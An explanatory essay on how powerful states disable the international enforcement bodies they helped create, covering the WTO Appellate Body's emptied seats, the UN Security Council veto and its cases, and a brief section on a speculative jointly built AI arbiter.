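# How powerful states disable the enforcement bodies they helped create, and what this means for an AI arbiter

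## What a shared enforcement body needs from its members

An enforcement body is a court, tribunal, council or inspectorate that states create together to judge or enforce their agreements. One example is the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has seven seats for people who hear appeals in trade disputes. All seven are now empty. On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 WTO members, proposed that the organisation start choosing people to fill them. The United States did not support the proposal, and it failed for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's summary of that day's meeting, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

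The Appellate Body is one case of a wider pattern. A powerful state helps design a shared body and later stops it from working, sometimes by using a right that the founding treaty gave it and sometimes by declining to do something the drafters assumed every member would do. The United Nations Security Council and several international courts are other cases. Some writers on artificial intelligence propose that rival powers jointly build an AI system to enforce the agreements between them, and the pattern matters to this proposal because such a system would also have members.

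### Why states create these bodies

States comply with many treaties that no court enforces. Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, give the example of two states whose border follows a river. Each wants land on the other side, but neither tries to take it because each knows the other would respond with force. This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which either player gains by cheating in any single round and only the prospect of later punishment deters them. The treaty lasts as long as the balance of power behind it.

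Cooperation becomes difficult when the two sides disagree about whether either has cheated. The United States and Mexico had this problem along the Rio Grande. Under their treaties, the border moved with the river if the banks eroded slowly but stayed put if the river jumped to a new channel. After the river flooded in 1864, nobody had good records of where it had run just before, and both governments claimed the Chamizal Tract, the land between the river's original course and its new one. Each side's experts could favour their own government, and each side could hold back land titles or surveys that helped the other. A neutral tribunal can hear both sets of experts, hire its own and demand the records. Posner and Yoo argue that a tribunal serves mainly to supply information about what cooperation now consists of, and that states then comply for the same reason as before, to avoid retaliation.

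Helfer and Slaughter (2005), replying to that article in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, think the benefit is larger because a tribunal makes a state's promises more believable. Monitoring treaty partners is expensive and many breaches are arguable, so without a tribunal a state can often break its word and deny it. A tribunal investigates the complaint and publicly names the violator. Sanctions then become more likely, other governments grow warier of signing agreements with the offender, and domestic groups that would benefit from the ruling press their government to comply. Everyone can foresee these consequences at the signing, so the promise is more credible from the start. Helfer and Slaughter expect states to want independent judges most when a treaty requires large changes to national law, governs a shared resource, or gives rights to private parties.

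Posner and Yoo disagree with Helfer and Slaughter about how much control states should keep over judges. Posner and Yoo prefer judges whom the parties choose for one dispute and need not choose again, because independent judges may rule according to moral ideals or the interests of outsiders, and states then stop using them. Helfer and Slaughter answer that a judge who yields to pressure does not make a state's promise more credible, because everyone can predict that the judge will yield. They favour what they call constrained independence, in which judges decide each case freely but states keep control of appointments, budgets and jurisdiction, which are slow or difficult to use against a tribunal. Both sides accept that states have these controls, but states that can use them to discipline a tribunal can also use them more forcefully to stop it from working.

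### Why no higher authority stands behind them

A domestic court works alongside an executive that has a monopoly on force and carries out its judgments, and a legislature that can change the law if citizens dislike how the judges read it. Posner and Yoo ask the reader to imagine the United States with courts but no president or Congress. Some people would still bring disputes to the judges, but the judges would have little power, and anyone who disliked their reading of the law would have no legislature to turn to. International tribunals are close to that position. *International Tribunals*, a law review article in the same rational-choice tradition, states that international tribunals lack a domestic court's power to sanction a defaulter by seizing person or property.

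Helfer and Slaughter argue that a tribunal adds something to a treaty even when nobody can force a state to obey either one, because a ruling makes a breach more damaging to the state through reputation, sanctions and domestic politics. This is a good answer to the worry that states can disobey rulings, but it depends on there being a ruling. A state that keeps the tribunal from ruling is never officially labeled a violator, and most of the consequences that Helfer and Slaughter describe start with that label.

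### The five dependencies

An enforcement body with no government above it depends on the members it judges for what it needs to operate. Five things matter most, and members can withhold each of them.

A shared enforcement body needs people to decide its cases. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, the treaty that governs its dispute system, requires three Appellate Body members to hear each case and sets their terms at four years, renewable once. If nobody makes new appointments, the bench empties within a few years. A WTO member can cause this by refusing to agree to any replacement.

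A shared enforcement body needs jurisdiction, the legal power to hear a case. A state gives a court that power by consenting to a treaty or by separately declaring that it accepts the court, and can take it away by withdrawing that consent or declaration. Members can also act together to narrow a court's jurisdiction for everyone.

A shared enforcement body also needs money and staff. The WTO budget covers the expenses of the Appellate Body's members. Governments that want to starve a body of money approve too small a budget or do not pay their contributions. Helfer and Slaughter write that members of the Security Council set up the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia to satisfy public opinion, then at first denied it the resources it needed to prosecute anyone. They later funded it amply.

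Its decisions also need legal effect. In a WTO dispute, a panel, usually of three people, hears the case first and writes a report. The report takes effect only when the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, adopts it. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, the losing state could keep a report from taking effect by objecting to its adoption.

Last, somebody has to carry out the decision. The WTO does not collect fines. If the losing member does not comply, the winner may ask for authority to suspend trade concessions, for example by raising tariffs on the loser's goods, up to the level of the harm it has suffered. The decision goes unenforced if the members who could act choose not to, as a small economy may well do when the loser is a large one.

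### Who can block what

The damage a single member can do depends on the rule for making decisions. Suppose a body has ten members and one empty seat, and nine members want to appoint a candidate but one objects.

| Rule | How it works | Result with one objector |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | A decision passes only if no member present formally objects | The seat stays empty |
| Reverse consensus | A decision passes unless every member present agrees to reject it | The candidate takes the seat |
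| Majority vote | A decision passes if more than half vote for it | The candidate takes the seat, nine votes to one |
| Veto | A named member has a legal right to stop a decision that has enough votes to pass | The seat stays empty if the objector holds the veto; otherwise the candidate takes it |
| Default rule | Something happens automatically when members fail to agree | It depends on the default: the outgoing judge might stay on, or an outside official might choose |

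Consensus is a little weaker than unanimity, because a member who is silent or absent does not block anything. It also differs from a veto, which belongs only to particular members. Under consensus every member has the same power to block, though most never use it. In this sense the United States has no veto at the WTO. Under reverse consensus, a decision passes almost automatically, because rejecting it requires the agreement of every member, including the state that wants it. A default rule can be added to any of the others, and it matters most alongside consensus, where members often fail to agree.

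The WTO treaty contains several of these rules. Consensus is the general rule, but reverse consensus applies at four points: setting up a panel, adopting a panel's report, adopting an Appellate Body report, and authorising retaliation. At the meeting of 24 November, Brazil asked for a panel to examine additional US duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on its goods, and the United States objected. Because this was Brazil's first request, the objection was enough to block it. If Brazil asks again, the members must set up the panel unless all those present, Brazil included, agree not to. The United States can therefore delay a panel by only one meeting, but it can block an appointment to the Appellate Body for as long as it likes, because appointments require ordinary consensus.

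The rules for what happens when members fail to act are just as uneven. If the parties to a dispute cannot agree on panellists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose them. The treaty has no such provision for the Appellate Body. It obliges members to fill vacancies as they arise, but gives nobody else the power to fill them if members don't. In 2005 Helfer and Slaughter wrote that they knew of no independent tribunal that still let a losing state block a ruling on its own, as GATT had. They were right about rulings, but they also noted that the most powerful WTO members had something close to a veto over who became a judge, which they counted among the ordinary ways of keeping a court moderate.

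### Disabling, defiance, exit and reform

A state disables an enforcement body by withholding something it depends on, so that it stops working for every member. This happened to the WTO's Appellate Body. The EU (2026) told the WTO's July meeting that the organisation had not guaranteed access to binding, two-stage dispute settlement since 11 December 2019. All members lost that guarantee, including the 132 that want the Appellate Body's seats filled. States also resist courts in other ways, and the differences affect which protections could help.

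Defiance is disobeying a ruling while leaving the body able to work. In the Chamizal dispute, arbitrators in 1911 gave the United States the land that erosion had added and gave Mexico the part that the flood had shifted. The United States refused the award, at least for a time. Blocking under GATT is harder to classify. A losing state that objected to a report's adoption denied it legal effect, which the body depended on its members to provide. But the objection applied only to that report, and panels could go on hearing other members' cases, so blocking was closer to defiance. If every loser had blocked every report against it, the result would have been hard to tell from disabling. Helfer and Slaughter add that one loud refusal by a powerful state, early in a tribunal's life, may ruin its standing.

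A state exits when it withdraws from a body or from its jurisdiction and the body keeps working for the other members. Trinidad and Tobago did this in 1998, when it left the American Convention on Human Rights over delays in handling petitions from prisoners on death row. The next year, Peru tried to leave the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights while remaining a party to the convention. The court ruled that it could not, and Peru remained a party. Had the move succeeded, it would still have counted as exit, because the court would have kept judging the other states. But a state that leaves the court and stays in the treaty keeps whatever influence the treaty gives its parties over the court, and no longer has to comply with the court's judgments.

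Good-faith reform is the hardest of the three to distinguish from disabling, because governments that disable a body usually say they want to improve it. In *Backlash against International Courts*, Madsen, Cebulak and Wiebusch (2018) distinguish pushback, which aims to influence a court's future rulings, from backlash, which leads to significant institutional reform or even the court's dismantling. The European Court of Human Rights faced pushback in 2012, when its member states systematically criticised it in the Brighton Declaration and agreed to shift the balance towards national institutions. The tribunal of the Southern African Development Community faced backlash when member governments suspended it after it ruled on land rights in Zimbabwe. The distinction is useful, but "backlash" covers both a court that still works after a major overhaul and one that its members have closed. Asking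 whether the body keeps working while its members argue about it is a cruder test, but it works better here.

The American position at the WTO is a borderline case. The United States accuses the Appellate Body of overreach, meaning that it created obligations members never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It does not accept that the body should operate fully while reform talks continue. Members met for those talks on 27 October to discuss alternative ways of settling disputes and ways of making panel reports final, and again straight after the November meeting to discuss access for poorer countries. According to the WTO summary, Colombia replied that reform talks are no reason to leave the seats empty. The United States may be sincere about reform, but by the cruder test it is still disabling the Appellate Body, which cannot hear any member's appeal in the meantime.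 Some members have joined the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which allows appeals to go to arbitration instead, but only in disputes between members who have joined.

Madsen, Cebulak and Wiebusch found in *Special Issue* (2018) that attempts to destroy a court's authority are very rare, while milder pushback is widespread. But they studied only five cases, and did so before the Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals. They also argue that many of these systems lack adequate channels for members to voice disagreement. This argument has held up better, and it may help to explain why a grievance about rulings can turn into a fight over appointments.

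### The proposal for an AI arbiter

An AI arbiter is an AI system that rival parties build jointly to judge, and perhaps enforce, their agreements. Nobody has built one. The forum essay *Freeing Thucydides* (2026), which its author labels speculative, credits the idea that AI could end such rivalries to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. It starts from a problem that Posner and Yoo describe. Rival states would almost always do better with a settlement than with a war, but a state that disarms cannot be sure its neighbour will keep the bargain, and no global institution has ever had enough force to bind great powers. The author hopes that an AI in control of weapons could come with strong guarantees that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer. Rivals might gain confidence in it by having their own AI systems train it jointly, by inspecting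 its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or by holding those weights in joint custody. The author concedes that inspecting weights does not by itself show how a system will behave, that somebody could sabotage the joint training, and that the settlement would serve whoever held power when the parties made it. One reader objected that rising stakes might bring war before any deal. The idea is still attractive because an arbiter that held the weapons would not have to wait for any member to act, whereas a state that wins a case at the WTO has to carry out the judgment itself.

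## A right to block written in from the start: the Security Council veto

The United Nations Security Council has come closer than any other shared body to holding weapons of its own. It can order every UN member to apply sanctions, and it can authorise states to use force. The drafters of the UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, also meant the Council to have national troops on call, but governments never signed the agreements to supply them. Five of the Council's 15 members hold permanent seats: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any of them can stop the Council from acting by voting no. Unlike the power to block at the WTO, this veto belongs only to these five, and the great powers demanded it before they would join.

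### What the Charter lets five members stop

The veto comes from Article 27(3) of the UN Charter. The current text, in the United Nations' *Chapter V*, says that a Council decision on anything except procedure needs nine votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this would let a permanent member block a decision by abstaining, but by long practice only a vote against does so. Procedural decisions, such as what to put on the agenda, need any nine votes. Members have sometimes disagreed about whether a matter was procedural, and the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) mentions vetoes cast on that question alone. Diplomats call this the double veto, because a permanent member can first insist that a proposal is not procedural and then vote it down.

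A vote against a proposal is a veto only if the proposal has the nine votes it needs. In March 2026 a Russian draft calling for a halt to military action in the Middle East received four votes, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN Security Council fails to pass Russian resolution on Middle East*, so the American vote against it was not a veto.

The same paragraph requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI of the Charter, on peaceful settlement, or under Article 52(3), on settlement through regional organisations. This requirement does not apply to Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and force. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions or force against itself, but it cannot veto a recommendation that it settle a dispute peacefully.

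In practice the duty to abstain has nearly disappeared. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the research organisation Security Council Report, lists eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 and cites a scholar's count of 16 failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution about its planned referendum in Crimea, and no Council member mentioned the duty when explaining its vote. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have kept quiet because other states could later use the rule against them. It is also often unclear who counts as a party to a dispute and whether a draft falls under Chapter VI.

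Article 94(2) of the UN Charter extends the veto to the enforcement of judgments by the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. If the losing state does not comply, the winner may go to the Security Council, which may recommend or order measures to enforce the judgment but does not have to. A party to a dispute must abstain only from votes under two other parts of the Charter, so a permanent member that loses in court can veto enforcement against itself.

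Under Articles 108 and 109 of the UN Charter, no permanent member of the Security Council can lose its veto without agreeing to it. Article 108 requires an amendment to win a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and then be ratified by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members. Article 109 allows a conference to review the whole Charter. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members can call one, so no permanent member can prevent it from meeting, but any changes it proposes need the same ratifications.

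### The argument at San Francisco

The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on the voting formula at Yalta in February 1945. Smaller states attacked it that spring at the San Francisco conference, which wrote the Charter. The great powers' case, put as an argument, went roughly like this:

Premise 1: Great powers will not join a body that others can turn against them.

Premise 2: A body without the great powers fails, as the League of Nations did.

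Premise 3: Using force against a great power means a world war.

Conclusion: Each great power must be able to stop the body from acting.

There is good evidence that the great powers would have stayed out of the UN without a veto. In a joint statement quoted by Security Council Report, they wrote that permanent members "could not be expected" to take on a duty to act because of a decision they had opposed. Senator Tom Connally, a member of the American delegation, told the other delegates they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy of the draft. The threat was believable because the US Senate had already kept the country out of the League, the UN's predecessor. The League's later history is further evidence. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1933, after the League condemned its conquest of Manchuria,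 and Italy left in 1937, after the League imposed sanctions over its invasion of Ethiopia.

But this shows only what the great powers chose, and they were bargaining when they announced it. The smaller states could not risk testing whether Washington or Moscow would have accepted a narrower right, because a refusal would have meant another organisation missing a great power. A right to block also did not guarantee that a great power would join. The League's Council generally needed unanimity, so the United States could have blocked most action as a member, but the Senate still rejected membership.

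The League comparison is weaker than it looks. Security Council Report attributes the League's troubles to the power of any member of its Council to block action and to the absence of the United States. The absence supports giving great powers what they ask for, but the gridlock is an argument against vetoes, and San Francisco only reduced the number of states that could cause it. American absence was also not the whole problem, since Britain and France belonged to the League throughout and in 1935 helped impose sanctions on Italy that left out oil. The premise is most convincing for a body that has to defeat armies, because one that gathers evidence or decides cases needs much less from the great powers.

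The danger of world war is the best of the three premises, and it has grown stronger since delegates signed the Charter in June 1945, about six weeks before the first atomic bomb fell on Japan. The Korean War came closest to testing it. In June 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council, so it could not veto the Council's recommendation that members help defend South Korea. By the end of the year, troops under the UN flag were fighting the army of the People's Republic of China. The war did not spread beyond Korea, so "means a world war" overstates the premise. But the American commander wanted to carry the war into China, and a sensible designer would not rely on similar restraint again.

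### Does the argument cover allies and investigations?

Together, the premises support a right to stop the Council from using force against a permanent member. The five took a much broader veto, and several delegations at San Francisco objected to its covering peaceful settlement. The great powers answered in their joint statement that even an investigation could start a chain of events ending in enforcement, so each of them had to be able to block the first step.

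A permanent member that fears war can let the inquiry go ahead and veto enforcement later. Blocking the inquiry also protects the state under investigation from an official finding that it broke the rules. Most of the benefits that Helfer and Slaughter expect from a tribunal start with such a finding. States can attack on their own without a finding, as the United States did in April 2017 when it fired missiles at a Syrian air base without the Council's authority and without waiting for the UN's investigators to name a culprit. This weakens the possible defense that a veto over inquiries keeps a finding against an ally from provoking such attacks.

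The argument applies better to vetoes that protect allies than to vetoes that block investigations. Great powers went to war in 1914 partly over smaller partners, and a UN force sent against a state that a nuclear power had promised to defend could start the same kind of war. The argument seems harder to apply to a call to stop fighting. In June 2025 the United States vetoed a draft resolution demanding a permanent ceasefire in Gaza, which the other 14 members supported (UN Geneva, *US vetoes Security Council resolution demanding permanent ceasefire in Gaza*, 2025).

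Most vetoes are now of this kind. Sievers and Daws, in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, count 58 draft resolutions that failed because of a veto between 2000 and September 2025. Of these, 19 concerned Israel, the Palestinians and the wider Middle East, and the United States vetoed 17 of them. Another 18 concerned Syria, and Russia vetoed all of them. Only five concerned Ukraine or Georgia, where Russia itself had gone to war. The distinction is not exact, since Russian forces also fought in Syria from 2015. Some of the drafts may also have deserved to fail. Russia argues that its opponents put texts to a vote to make it look bad, and that the veto ought to push members towards compromise. That may be true of some drafts, but it does not explain why preventing a world war requires a veto over them.

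### Nicaragua, October 1986

In June 1986 the World Court found that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels against Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua took the matter to the Council in July, and the United States vetoed a draft resolution. Nicaragua returned in October, this time relying on Article 94, with a draft that called for full and immediate compliance with the judgment but threatened no sanctions. On 28 October eleven members voted for it, France, Thailand and the United Kingdom abstained, and the United States vetoed it. The American government maintained that the court had never had jurisdiction, so there was nothing to comply with. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, the UN's own list of vetoes, includes both.

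Six days later the General Assembly made the same call by 94 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions, but such resolutions are not binding. The veto denied the World Court one thing it depends on, someone to carry out its decisions, in a single case. The Court went on hearing other states' disputes, so the veto was closer to defying the Court than to disabling it. The effect on later cases is harder to measure, but any state that sues a permanent member now knows that the Council will not enforce a ruling in its favor.

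### Syria, October and November 2017

Russia voted to create the body that investigated chemical attacks in Syria, and later disabled it. In August 2015 the Council unanimously set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on such weapons. OPCW inspectors could already establish whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, and the new body was meant to identify who. It had a one-year mandate, which the Council renewed for another year in November 2016. By then its investigators had blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for one attack with mustard gas.

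The investigators were due to report on 26 October 2017 on a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. On 24 October Russia vetoed an American draft to renew their mandate, saying that members should read the report first. In the report, the investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Russia rejected their findings, partly because they had not visited the town, and wanted them to do the work again. On 16 November Russia vetoed a second American draft, while the text it preferred got only four votes. The next day it vetoed a Japanese proposal to extend the mandate for 30 days, which twelve members supported, and the mandate ended that night.

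Russia was right that nobody from the mechanism had gone to Khan Shaykhun, which the investigators had considered too dangerous. But if Russia wanted better methods, 30 more days would have given members time to negotiate them. The closure also ended the mechanism's work on attacks by Islamic State, a group Russia had no wish to protect.

### North Korea, March 2024

Since 2009 a panel of experts had monitored the UN sanctions on North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, and the Council had renewed its mandate every year with Russia's support. By early 2024 the panel was looking into reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons for its war in Ukraine, which the sanctions forbid. Russia asked the Council to put an end date on the sanctions themselves. Other members refused, and on 28 March Russia vetoed the renewal. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to destroying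 a security camera to avoid being caught red-handed. Thirteen members had voted for the renewal, and China had abstained.

The panel closed at the end of April, but the sanctions stayed in force. They had no end date, and Russia could not remove them without a new resolution, which the United States could veto. Russia had an obvious interest in the vote but no duty to abstain, because the Council renews sanctions panels under Chapter VII, where that duty does not apply.

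### Mandates that end unless the Council renews them

The Syrian and North Korean bodies were easy to close because their mandates had end dates. A monitoring panel created for one year needs nine votes and no veto each year to continue, so a single permanent member can end it by voting no. If the same panel had no end date, closing it would take nine votes and no veto, so a single permanent member could keep it open. The voting rule is the same in both cases, and the veto helps whichever permanent member prefers what happens when the Council does nothing.

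Two cases from the autumn of 2026 follow this pattern. UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 under a procedure from the 2015 nuclear deal, along with a panel of experts to monitor them. The panel's mandate was to end on 26 September 2026, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an American draft, supported by eleven members, to extend the mandate by a year. Russia denied that the Council still had a legal basis to discuss the matter. Lederer (2026), in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, notes that the sanctions remain in effect.

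The second case ended with a UN mission losing its mandate, an outcome neither side had proposed. The mission had been in Western Sahara since 1991, watching a ceasefire and preparing a referendum on the territory's future. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, describes two drafts that the Council considered on 30 October, the day before the mandate ran out. The American draft favoured Moroccan sovereignty and would have closed the mission at the end of April 2027. Eleven members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it. The Russian draft would simply have extended the mission for a year, and it failed with three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions. Either draft would have kept the mission open for at least six more months.

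Removing end dates would not solve the problem. The Council's 1990 sanctions on Iraq had no end date, so for years the United States and Britain could keep them in place even though other members wanted them eased. Governments also ask for end dates because they are wary of creating something they cannot later close. Russia might not have voted for a permanent Syrian inquiry in 2015, and then there would have been no findings.

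### How often the five use it

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) gives totals up to 7 April 2026. The table adds the vetoes of 17 September and 30 October but leaves out two cast in private ballots on choosing a Secretary-General, which some counts include. Any other vetoes since April would raise the totals.

| Permanent member | Vetoes since 1946 | Of which since 1990 | Of which on applications to join the UN |
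|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 158 | 44 | 51 |
| United States | 94 | 27 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 23 | 20 | 2 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 323 | 91 | 60 |

Almost a third of Soviet and Russian vetoes blocked applications for UN membership, nearly all of them in the UN's first years, when Moscow thought the Assembly too friendly to the West. The United States cast its first veto in 1970 and has cast more than any other country since. Britain and France often used their vetoes in the 1970s and 1980s, partly to protect South Africa from sanctions. Neither has cast one since December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a resolution condemning the US invasion of Panama. The 1990s had the fewest vetoes of any decade. Vetoes have since become more common, and the seven drafts vetoed in 2024 were the most in any year since 1986.

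These numbers leave out vetoes that were threatened but never cast. Sponsors often weaken or drop a draft they expect to lose, usually without a record. In one recent case that did become public, a draft resolution in the spring of 2026 would have approved the use of force to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which war had largely closed to shipping. The Journal's *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* reports that Russia, China and France objected, and that the sponsors removed every reference to offensive action. Russia and China still vetoed the weaker text on 7 April. France had helped to change the draft without casting a veto, so its zero in the table understates its influence.

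### Taking a veto to the General Assembly

In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted a proposal led by Liechtenstein. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly must now meet within ten working days to debate the subject, unless an emergency special session is already discussing it. The United States, Britain and France co-sponsored the resolution. They gave up little by doing so, because Britain and France had not used the veto for 32 years and the Assembly was already debating most of the issues on which the United States used it.

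The rule has led permanent members to explain their vetoes to the whole membership. Security Council Report found that every vetoing member had done so through the end of 2025, although the rule does not oblige them to speak. There is no sign that it has made them more reluctant to use the veto. The UN library lists 17 draft resolutions vetoed in the first 41 months after the rule took effect, and eight in the 41 months before. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza explain much of the increase, and nobody can say how many vetoes there would have been without the rule, but any deterrent effect must be small.

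The debates can also come too late. The Assembly discussed the Iran panel on 1 October 2026, five days after the panel's mandate was due to end. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said the rule "cannot substitute" for effective action by the Council. The debate on Western Sahara began on 10 November, ten days after the mission's mandate ended, and García (2026), in *La Asamblea General de la ONU deja al descubierto las diferencias*, writes that the first day brought no new decision on the territory's status. After the North Korean veto, the Assembly met nearly three weeks before the panel was to close, but the panel still closed because the Assembly has no power to renew a Council mandate.

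An older procedure, Uniting for Peace, which the Assembly created in November 1950 during the Korean War, lets it do more than debate. If disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting, either nine Council members or a majority of the Assembly can call an emergency special session. The Council's vote to call one is procedural, so no veto applies. By a two-thirds majority, the session can recommend collective measures, including force in the case of an attack. The Council has used the procedure eight times, most recently over Ukraine in February 2022, and the Assembly has used it five times.

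The Uniting for Peace procedure, which lets the General Assembly take up a crisis when a veto blocks the Security Council, worked best in 1956. Britain and France had invaded Egypt with Israel and vetoed two Council drafts on the crisis. The Council called an emergency session of the Assembly over their objections. The Assembly demanded a ceasefire and created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force, which entered with Egypt's consent. British and French troops left by the end of the year, though American financial pressure on Britain probably did more than the resolutions to get them out. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, no member had comparable leverage over Russia that it was willing to use, and the Assembly's condemnation did not stop the invasion.

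The Assembly has had more success when it does not need anyone to obey it. In December 2016, with the Council deadlocked, it used an ordinary resolution, not Uniting for Peace, to set up a body that collects and preserves evidence of crimes in Syria for future trials. In November 2022 an emergency session recommended a register of the damage Russia had done in Ukraine, and six months later the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states, created one in The Hague. Ukrainians can now record their losses there, though Russia has no obligation to pay for them.

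## Blocking appointments: the WTO Appellate Body

The United States closed the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body by objecting to new appointments and waiting for existing terms to expire. The WTO calls the seven people on the Appellate Body its members, but many writers call them judges, which avoids confusing them with the member states. The end date of each judge's term was public, so every government could foresee the closure.

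### From complaint to retaliation

A WTO dispute begins when one government formally asks another to consult about a trade measure it considers illegal. If the two governments don't settle within 60 days, the complaining government can ask the Dispute Settlement Body for a panel, which the other side can delay by one meeting. The panel hears arguments from both governments and other interested members, then shows the parties a draft so that they can contest particular points. The WTO treaty on dispute settlement allows at most nine months between the panel's creation and its final report. Panels can take much longer, and a recent one on American tax credits took 16 months.

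If neither government appeals the panel's report, the Dispute Settlement Body has 60 days from its circulation to adopt it, and adoption makes it binding. If one does appeal, three of the seven judges review the panel's legal reasoning but not its findings of fact, and have at most 90 days to uphold, modify or reverse it. The Dispute Settlement Body then has 30 days to adopt the result. Appeals were routine while the Appellate Body worked. In 2016 governments appealed 88 per cent of panel reports, up from an average of 68 per cent over the previous ten years.

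Once a report is binding, the losing government must comply immediately or within a reasonable period, normally no more than 15 months. If it misses the deadline, the winner can ask for permission to suspend trade concessions, which the treaty treats as a last resort. Meanwhile the ruling stays on the Dispute Settlement Body's agenda, and the loser must report in writing on its progress before each meeting. This can go on for decades. Members adopted a ruling against part of US copyright law in 2000, and the US was still filing status reports in May 2026. That month's report was the 245th addendum to the first, judging by the document number in *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

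### Where a single objection counts

The treaty's drafters prevented a single member from blocking almost every step of a dispute, but they did not extend this protection to the appointment of judges. Appointments require consensus under the general rule in Article 2.4, because Articles 17.1 and 17.2, which create the Appellate Body and provide for appointments to it, make no exception.

| Decision | Article | Rule | Can one member stop it? |
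|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a panel | 6.1 | Reverse consensus at the second request | No, it can only delay it by a meeting |
| Adopt a panel report that nobody has appealed | 16.4 | Reverse consensus | No |
| Appoint or reappoint a judge | 17.2, read with 2.4 | Consensus | Yes |
| Adopt an appeal report | 17.14 | Reverse consensus | No |
| Authorise retaliation | 22.6 | Reverse consensus | No |

Under Article 16.4, once a party has appealed a panel report, the Dispute Settlement Body may not consider adopting it until the appeal is complete. The treaty caps appeals at 90 days, and the drafters apparently saw no need to provide for an appeal that never ends. A member that prevents appointments can therefore keep appeals from being completed and rulings from becoming binding, a power the drafters had meant to abolish.

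In 2017 seven Latin American countries argued, in a proposal described by Third World Network, that members had been legally obliged to fill one empty seat since the day after its occupant's term ended. The wording of Article 17.2 supports them. But the duty falls on the members as a group, and under Article 2.4 any one member can stop the group from fulfilling it. Some lawyers think the members could lawfully fill the seats by a vote, but the members have not tried this.

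### How the seats emptied

The Appellate Body has seven seats with four-year terms, so WTO members have to make an appointment or reappointment about every seven months. An appeal needs three judges, so the body can keep working, though more slowly, with four vacancies but not with five. If terms ended at even intervals and nobody new joined, the fifth vacancy would come about 27 months after the first, and it actually came after 29.

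| Date | What had changed | Judges in office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2016 | All seats full | 7 |
| 1 June 2016 | Yuejiao Zhang (China) and Seung Wha Chang (South Korea) had left | 5 |
| 1 December 2016 | Hong Zhao (China) and Hyun Chong Kim (South Korea) joined | 7 |
| 1 July 2017 | Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández (Mexico) had left | 6 |
| August 2017 | Kim resigned to become South Korea's trade minister | 5 |
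| 12 December 2017 | Peter Van den Bossche (Belgium) had left | 4 |
| 1 October 2018 | Shree Servansing (Mauritius) had left | 3 |
| 11 December 2019 | Ujal Singh Bhatia (India) and Thomas Graham (United States) had left | 1 |
| 1 December 2020 | Zhao had left | 0 |

The United States had already objected to particular judges under Obama. In 2011 his administration declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, an American, and in 2016 it blocked a second term for Chang because it disliked rulings he had taken part in. Members later filled the seats by consensus and without American objection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*, written for the US Congress. Six months after Chang left, the Appellate Body was back to full strength. The Obama administration used its power to influence who the judges were and perhaps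 how they ruled, but it still allowed the seats to be filled.

The Trump administration extended the objection to every candidate. After Ramírez-Hernández's second term ended in June 2017, members could not agree even to start looking for a successor. That October, Intellectual Property Watch's *No Progress On WTO Appellate Body Appointments As Ranks Thinning* (2017) reported that the United States was still blocking the selection process. In August 2018 the United States refused Servansing a second term, which left only three judges, the number required to hear an appeal.

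Other members tried to address the American complaint that the judges were exceeding their powers. David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, led talks that produced a draft decision on 28 November 2019. South Centre's *Lights Go Out at the WTO's Appellate Body* (2019), from a think tank of developing countries, treats the draft as a set of concessions to Washington, including language to limit appeals to questions of law. The United States kept blocking appointments. The terms of two of the last three judges ended on 10 December, and from the next day the Appellate Body could not hear new appeals. The judges finished a few appeals they had already heard, the last in June 2020. Zhao, the only judge left, served until 30 November 2020 but could not decide appeals alone.

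The Appellate Body stopped working in December 2019, but the United States had begun blocking appointments about two and a half years earlier. Reports often confuse the two dates. Kanth (2026), in *DSB chair moves to restart DSS reform talks*, describes the American refusal of May 2026 as the 97th since December 2019. Members consider the appointments proposal about once a month, and only 77 months had passed since the shutdown, so the count must have started earlier.

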